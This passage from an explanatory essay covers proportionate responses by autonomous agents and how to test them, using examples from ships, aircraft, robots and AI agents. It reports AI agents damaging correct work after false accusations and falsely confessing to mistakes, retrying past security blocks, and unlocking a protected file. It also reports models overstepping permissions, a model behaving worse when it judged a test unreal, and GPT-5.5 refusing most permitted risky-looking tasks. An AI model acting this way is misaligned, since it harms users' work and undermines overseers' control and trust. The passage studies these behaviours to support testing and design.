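Requiring more evidence before irreversible actions seems to help. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work while trying to fix it. This over-correction fell by about 72% when a gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. False confessions, in which agents admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, fell much less, so the gate protected the work even when the agent accepted the accusation.

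### A budget for repeated failure

Suppose the agent asks, gets no answer and has five minutes left. Asking is no longer a useful alternative, so the necessity test compares ending the process only with waiting. That raises the permitted extra harm from about 14 minutes to 22 minutes, but the expected harm is still 162 minutes. The proportionality test and the cap don't change. The failure of a mild response removes one alternative to a harsh response but doesn't reduce the harm the harsh response would do.

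Repeated mild responses can add up, though. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar describes a trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever may stop it safely, or may send it round a loop where it kills one person and then heads for the five again. Philosophers disagree about whether earlier deaths should count when someone decides whether to pull the lever again:

| View | Treatment of harm already done | Difficulty |
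|---|---|---|
| Quota | It uses up a fixed budget | After one death, nobody may risk even a stranger's finger to save the five |
| Prospective | It is irrelevant, except as evidence about the next attempt | If one pull is justified, so is every later pull at the same odds |
| Discount | It weakens the reasons for trying again, but never removes them | Someone has to choose the discount rate |

Lazar favours the discount view, partly because people who have already had a fair chance of rescue have a weaker claim to another. Uzan (2020) counts four camps in the debate, so it is far from settled.

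A program could apply the discount view by multiplying k by

f + (1 − f)/2^(C/c)

where C is the harm the agent has already done to others during the task, c sets how quickly the discount grows, and f is the lowest value it can reach. With f at one-quarter and c at 24 minutes, doing 24 minutes of harm reduces k from 0.2 to 0.125. It never falls below 0.05, so the agent can always take a response that does very little harm for a large benefit.

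A fixed budget that a person can extend is safer for most agents, because under the prospective view an agent that is always optimistic about its next attempt never has to stop. In the file example, a budget of k times the harm at stake is 24 minutes, enough for four questions but not five. The agent should also lower its estimate of success after each failure, since someone who has ignored three messages will probably ignore a fourth.

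Agents keep trying after they are blocked. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under security restrictions. In trials where an agent met a network block, it met such blocks 10.5 times on average. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) warns that an agent stopped from repeating itself by the paper's own methods may try something new and more harmful, and concludes that agents still need a limit on their total number of steps.

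### Comparing values with no common measure

The file example is easy because everything being compared is measured in minutes. But a response might save money by exposing someone's medical records, or finish a task by deceiving a stranger. Critics say proportionality requires comparing things that have no common scale. Veel, in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, quotes US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who likened such comparisons to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

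The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a stronger version of the objection. Suppose neither a career in law nor one as a clarinettist seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right. So the two careers seem not to be equal, even though neither is better. Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague, and others reply that the careers are comparable in a looser way, which they call rough equality or parity.

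Designers don't have to settle this debate, because a response rule only has to permit or forbid each response. They can choose a range of exchange rates and permit a response only if it passes at every rate in the range. In the original example with five minutes left, ending the process passes only if a minute of the colleague's time is worth less than about a tenth of a minute of the manager's. Few people would accept that rate, so the agent can reject ending the process without knowing the exact one. With automatic saving, ending the process passes as long as a minute of the colleague's time is worth no more than about 1.6 minutes of the manager's. If reasonable people might put it at two minutes, the agent should not end the process.

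This approach gives the other party the benefit of the doubt, which is appropriate when that party may be innocent. It doesn't work when the range is so wide that almost every response fails. Exposing medical records to meet a deadline is probably such a case, and prohibiting it is more honest than inventing a figure for the harm.

### Numbers, prohibitions and judgement

Systems have combined prohibitions with numerical limits since at least the late 2000s, when Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. This program checked each proposed attack before the drone could fire. It first applied prohibitions, such as those on attacking hospitals and cultural sites, and a single violation blocked the attack. The drone's orders also had to require the attack. The governor then searched for the weapon and release point that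 would do the least damage to bystanders, and compared that damage with a limit based on the target's military importance.

In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery. In another, it selected a release point that spared a hospital and an apartment block, but allowed for the possibility that people in a taxi might die. The order of the checks is sensible because it prevents any amount of military advantage from justifying an attack on the hospital. But the damage limits were hypothetical, and the design assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately and quantify its certainty, which is the hardest part when the other party is unidentified.

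Later work on weapons addressed both problems. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a way to assess whether a weapon is legally and ethically ready for use. Zając examines whether autonomous weapons can comply with proportionality at all.

Ranked prohibitions are easier to check than numerical limits because they don't depend on estimates of harm, but they can conflict. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a system of explicit reasons and priorities. It describes a patient who tells an AI that he intends to harm himself, reveals where he is going and asks it not to intervene. The AI has a duty to report the danger and a duty to keep his location private, and no order of priority resolves the conflict in this example.

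Case-by-case judgement can handle situations that no rule anticipated, and an administrator who knows the colleague may make a better decision about the locked file than any formula. Current models are a weak substitute for that person. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that correctly recognised a file as protected but unlocked it anyway. A model's judgement also leaves an investigator little to check. If the model instead follows a rule and logs its estimates, the investigator can tell whether the limit, the probability estimate or the harm estimate was wrong.

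A simulation in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) offers some support for combining fixed rules with weighing benefits. Its agents had an assigned task but could also rescue people they met along the way. The agent that weighed benefits within fixed rules broke no rules and rescued more people than an agent that only followed rules or one that only weighed benefits, which broke the most rules. The simulated world was simple and its rules were clear, so real systems would probably show a smaller advantage.

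For an agent that ends processes, the fixed rules would cover its authority, the cap and any harm that the company refuses to price. The three tests would then choose among the remaining responses, and a person would decide when the rules conflict or the estimates are too uncertain. Designers can find some conflicts before the agent runs. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) translates rules into formal logic so that software can detect pairs of rules that an agent cannot always obey together. The method also checks that the rules still allow the agent to do its job. If no workable combination of rules and abilities exists, abandoning the agent is a valid result.

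## Testing whether responses are proportionate

A rule for locked files can have sensible limits and still work badly, because the system may make poor estimates or fail to follow the rule. Testers check for these problems by running the system through many situations and comparing what it did with what it should have done. Counting accidents is not enough, since a system that overreacts to everything may have very few.

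### Deciding the right answer first

For each scenario, the testers write down the least severe response that would deal with the obstruction, given what the system could know at the time. They should do this before any runs, because people who know how a run ended tend to approve of whatever worked. Several people should judge each scenario independently, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

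People judging whether a response is proportionate will probably disagree a lot. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students label 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, and two agreed on another 70. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should choose. One model's score changed by as much as 25 points depending on which student's labels were used as the reference, although the ranking of the models was much more stable.

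If the judges split between two neighbouring steps, testers can accept either. If one judge would wait and another would end the process, the rule is probably unclear there, and its author should clarify it before anyone tests a system on it. Testers who drop such scenarios without reporting it make the system look better than it is.

### Scoring each kind of error

Suppose two collision-avoidance programs each steer a stand-on ship through the same 1,000 simulated crossings. The judges decided that holding course was enough in 700 of them, that the ship also needed to sound the doubt signal in 200, and that it had to turn in 100. The results are invented:

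| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Over-response, in the 900 crossings that did not need a turn | 36 (4%) | 450 (50%) |
| Under-response, in the 300 crossings where holding course was not enough | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) |
| Typical time to first signal, once there is doubt | 20 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Typical time to resume course, once the other ship is past and clear | 1 minute | 9 minutes |

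Programs A and B have the same number of collisions but need opposite corrections, which the collision count alone would not show. Program A's collisions happened because it held its course too long. Program B turns in half of the crossings where it should have held its course, which would make most captains wary of meeting it. Both of its collisions happened because the give-way ship turned at the same time.

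A system can over-respond only when a more severe step than the situation calls for is available, so a test made up entirely of emergencies can't detect over-response. Testers should also record how many steps too far the system went, since a needless signal matters much less than a needless turn. Timing starts when the judges think the condition was met. Runs in which the ship never resumes its course have to stay in the results, because excluding them would leave the worst failures out of the average.

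*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) separately scores a ship's give-way duties, its stand-on duties and the severity of any collision. It measures severity by the speed at which the vessels meet.

Real systems also differ in which error they make more often. In Pochampally's test, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20% and 29%. Pochampally calls acting too readily "under-intervention", because the agent involved the user too little. On a response ladder, the same error is an over-response, so comparing published results requires checking which error each term refers to.

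### Changing one thing at a time

A system can agree with the judges often without reacting to anything that matters. Pochampally showed this with a crude keyword rule, written after seeing the scenarios, that mostly asks for permission whenever a risky-sounding word appears. The rule agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten AI models.

Paired scenarios expose this kind of rule. The two scenarios in a pair differ in only one feature, such as whether an agent moves a picture to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), whereas the models responded to the change in 46% to 71%.

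For an unidentified party, the most useful pairs change only its identity or only its behaviour:

| What stays the same | What changes | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two ships on crossing courses | The give-way ship is now a trawler with its nets out | Yes, because the other ship must now give way |
| Two ships on crossing courses | The give-way ship flies a different flag | No |
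| Two ships on crossing courses | The give-way ship keeps going instead of turning | Yes, once its failure to act is apparent |
| Something moves towards a car's lane | The software's label changes from "pedestrian" to "unknown" | No, the car should still slow down |
| A process has locked a file | Its owner logged out yesterday instead of typing a minute ago | Yes, if other evidence also suggests a crash |

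Pairs of test cases where the response should stay the same are as important as pairs where it should change. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on four versions of each task, varying separately whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission. GPT-5.5 was safe in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. A version of Qwen 3.8 with its safety training removed completed 90.2% of those permitted tasks but was safe in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones. Both models seem to have a general level of caution that depends too little on permission.

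Both errors can be reduced at once. When Yang and colleagues added a module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, agents completed on average 18 percentage points more of the permitted work that looked risky and blocked 5 points more of the forbidden actions that looked routine.

An agent that can't use its tools will also appear restrained, so Liu and colleagues report how often an agent correctly holds back in the pairs where it completed the matching task.

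It is hard to write pairs that differ only in stakes or only in reversibility. A review of Pochampally's 24 pairs found that 13 also differed in some other way, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the faulty pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent reaction to higher stakes fell from 42 percentage points to 12. Someone other than the author should check each pair before the test.

### How many clean trials are enough

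Severe failures are rare, so a short test will usually miss them. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and more if any of them fails:

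| Failures | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

Each ship program above had two collisions in 1,000 crossings, so its true rate could be as high as 6.3 in 1,000. The programs' collision rates might therefore differ considerably without the test showing it. Over-responses are much more common, so 1,000 crossings per program are easily enough to show the difference in over-response rates.

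Testers often count more trials than they have. Running 30 tasks 100 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, since agents tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. If engineers change the software after a failure, testers have to restart the count.

Trials in which the rule never applied shouldn't count. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues trained a ship-steering program that complied with the collision rules in 95.7% of random scenarios. The rules required something of it in only 21% of those scenarios, and in these it complied 78.3% of the time. If the rules apply in 21% of scenarios, a tester would need about 14,300 random scenarios to get 3,000 that count.

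### Ships: scoring the rules and searching for failures

Temporal logic lets software check rules about how things change over time, using terms such as "always" and "eventually". In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) translated eight of the COLREGs into temporal logic. Each run gets a score from −1 to 1 for each rule. A positive score is a pass, but one close to zero means the ship nearly broke the rule.

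One set of example limits for Rule 17 is based on the time left until the ships are closest. Under these limits, the stand-on ship must hold its course until seven minutes remain, may then act, and must act once five minutes remain. The other ship should never get within two minutes. The suggested limits are meant to be adjusted to the vessel and the location.

In one test, a ship meets one vessel head-on while a second crosses from its port side, so it has to turn for the first and hold its course for the second. Neither of the other vessels manoeuvres. If the ship turns to starboard, it comes too close to the crossing vessel and scores −1 on Rule 17. If it sails a full circle before turning, it passes every rule, though it scores only 0.01 on Rule 8, which requires early and obvious action.

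The full circle also scores a perfect 1 on Rule 17, even though that rule is about holding course, and a navigator on the crossing ship might disagree with that score. Testers should therefore show the judges a sample of scored runs, including some with top marks, to check that the formula measures what the judges care about.

Near misses also help testers choose which scenarios to run next. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) uses scores from earlier runs to select new runs, so the simulator spends less time on encounters the ship handles easily.

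Testers can go further by using an automated search to try to make the system fail. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer two ships into a third that was running collision-avoidance software. They penalised abrupt changes of course to keep the two ships' movements plausible. The search caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases.

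The researchers then changed the software under test to turn to port instead of starboard, which the COLREGs mostly discourage. The same search caused only 19 collisions, which could have made the new version look much safer, but it caused 55 after they retrained it on both versions. A search that finds few failures may be poorly suited to the system, so testers should retrain it after every substantial change and use more than one method. In one of the cases, a different search algorithm found a collision that the main one had missed.

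The 68% collision rate was measured with two ships pursuing the third, so it does not apply to ordinary traffic. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. Before counting one as an under-response, the tester should check whether any manoeuvre open to the ship would have prevented it.

Engineers can also train a ship on the failures that a search finds. Müller and colleagues did this and raised compliance from 78% to about 90% on random scenarios where a rule applied. But the ships reached their destination only about 45% of the time, down from 75%, and made larger evasive manoeuvres in some encounters. This may be over-response, which a test of compliance alone would not have detected.

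### Aircraft: proving that a response is safe

ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, has 16 graduated advisories for pilots. They range from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to an instruction to climb or descend at at least 2,500 feet per minute. A further message, "clear of conflict", means that the pilot does not need to do anything.

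The collision avoidance system ACAS X chooses an advisory from a table of scores, in which a near collision carries a large penalty and any advisory carries a small one. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that the table has about 29 million regions and produces at least half a trillion cases, far too many to verify directly. They instead proved which situations are safe, meaning that a pilot who follows the advisory can always keep the other aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers can then check the table's advisories against these "safe regions".

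A proof covers every case within its assumptions, which no number of successful trials can do, but its value depends heavily on those assumptions. Earlier proofs for ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft would keep flying straight. Cleaveland and colleagues allow it to manoeuvre within limits, but no proof can guarantee an aircraft's safety from one that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

The pilot's reaction time also matters. The specification allows five seconds for the pilot to respond to a first instruction to climb, then assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. A pilot in level flight who responds in five seconds, accelerates at that minimum rate and reaches a steady climb of 1,500 feet per minute gains 100 feet in about 10.6 seconds. A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond needs about 15.6 seconds to gain the same height, so a proof that assumes a five-second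 response does not cover this case.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks one of the early ACAS X proofs, points to the same dependence on reaction time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires engineers to show that the model behind a proof is itself valid. The proof must cover how the aircraft move as well as what the software outputs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, so its results don't carry over directly to the real systems.

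Testers could also use the safe regions to check whether an advisory was necessary, which a proof of safety doesn't show. If a milder advisory would also have been safe in the same situation, the stronger one was an over-response.

### Robots and cars: measured contact and scenario suites

For a robot that may touch people, testers can measure the force of impact by having the arm hit a padded spring fitted with a force sensor. The spring must be about as stiff as the body part it represents. According to the contact force formula given earlier, a spring four times as stiff as the body part doubles the reading, while one that is too soft lowers it and can make a dangerous robot appear safe.

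*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition puts the separation formula in a binding annex and the method for measuring contact in an advisory annex, which covers padding, spring stiffness and how to test the worst case.

Testers also need a limit to compare the measurement with. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reviews newer impact experiments that distinguish the force at which contact begins to hurt from the most force people will tolerate, and report how both vary between people and parts of the body. Choosing which to use as the limit is a decision about proportionality that sensor data can't settle. The review also notes that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a tool with half the contact area has to move at half the speed. To measure over-response, testers can count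 how many protective stops in a shift happened when nobody was in danger.

Developers of driverless cars often test them with scenario suites, which are collections of traffic situations with variations on each. Volvo's 20 simulated variations of the Tempe crash were a small suite. Even if all 20 runs had succeeded, the failure rate in that situation could still have been as high as about 14%, and the runs would not have tested any other situation.

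A test suite contains only scenarios that somebody thought of, so one based on the assumptions of Uber's designers would have left out people crossing away from a crosswalk. After each incident, testers should add related scenarios, including harmless ones. After Waymo's trouble on freeways, for example, they should add empty lanes closed by cones and open lanes with a few stray cones on the shoulder, to test whether the car can recognise a closure or simply stops whenever it detects cones.

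### Testing AI agents

A test of whether an AI agent oversteps its permissions should make the forbidden action possible but unnecessary. If software blocks that action, a run without violations may show only that the block works. If no permitted route exists, testers can't tell whether the agent oversteps readily or only when it is stuck. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept both the permitted and forbidden routes open in AuthorizationBench. They also let each run continue after the agent had finished its task, because an agent can overstep afterwards. Impossible tasks are worth testing too, but separately, as in AgentAbstain.

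The agent must be able to reach the principal, because otherwise it can't ask, and testers learn nothing from its failure to do so. The simulated principal that Zhang and colleagues used never volunteers where the limits are, since that would do part of the agent's job for it. Testers should also include principals who answer late or not at all.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing it during a task. All ten models Pochampally tested chose to ask less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Equivalent wordings of the question also changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

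The three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time when an explicit written policy determined the right decision. The cases were simple, but the result is encouraging for people who write rules because it suggests that much of the trouble comes from instructions that leave the agent's authority unclear.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it decides that nobody real can get hurt, as Claude Mythos 5 often did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined represent test prompts and real-use prompts differently inside the network. The models therefore have information that distinguishes the two, but the finding doesn't show that they always act on it.

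A single figure for how often a model suspects a test is not very useful. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that different suspicions have different effects, and that a model is more likely to comply if it thinks someone is testing its capabilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Testers can also use paired scenarios, running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a company called Example Corp, and report any difference in how often the agent oversteps.

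A test that leaves the forbidden route open must not let the agent reach real people or systems through it. The tests behind the 2026 incidents lacked this safeguard. Testers should block internet access at a point the agent can't control and confirm before each run that it is blocked. They should also use simulated email and payment services, check that invented company names don't match real ones, and make sure that both the agent and a person can end the run.

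An isolated test setting should still look real, or the agent may treat it as a game. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels* (2025) describes a solution to a similar problem in ship testing, where a real vessel has to avoid simulated traffic so that a failed manoeuvre endangers nobody.

### What to log, and when to reopen the rule

Once the system is in use, its log should contain enough detail for a reviewer to repeat the judges' work. For each obstruction, it should record the measurements that set off the trigger, the system's estimates of probability and harm, the milder steps it rejected, the step it took and who authorised that step. It should also record the times of the first signal, any reply and the return to a milder step, along with the software version and any effect on other people.

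Reviewers should look at every severe response and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, they will miss cases where the robot did too little, since a robot that drives past a sick person under a tarpaulin generates no alarm. They should grade each case before they learn how it ended, so that the outcome doesn't influence the grade.

Software can do some of this testing in real time. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks temporal-logic versions of ship rules. It calculates the lowest and highest scores across the positions the other vessel could plausibly reach. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of zero, the monitor can't determine whether the rule's condition holds, so the case is a good one for a person to review. In simulation and with model vessels in waves, the monitor detected risk better than the measures it was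 compared with.

The rule's author should decide in advance which findings reopen it:

| Finding | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to an outsider, or a response above the cap | The most severe steps, after a single case |
| More failures than the tests allowed for | The triggers, and whether the test scenarios resemble real use |
| People often reverse what the system did | The judges' idea of an adequate step |
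| Responses continue after the obstruction has gone | The step-down rule |
| Operators or principals answer more slowly than expected | The time limits and the staffing |
| People have learned to set off the response on purpose | Whether the trigger is too easy to imitate |

For less serious failures, the rule's author needs to set how many will reopen the rule. If tests put the failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, four or more failures in the first 1,000 uses would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold. Checking again after every use would produce false alarms more often, and Wald's sequential probability ratio test is better suited to such continuous checking.

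After any change to the rule, testers should rerun every scenario, including the harmless ones. A change that makes Program A turn earlier may prevent its two collisions but leave it turning across as many ships as Program B does.
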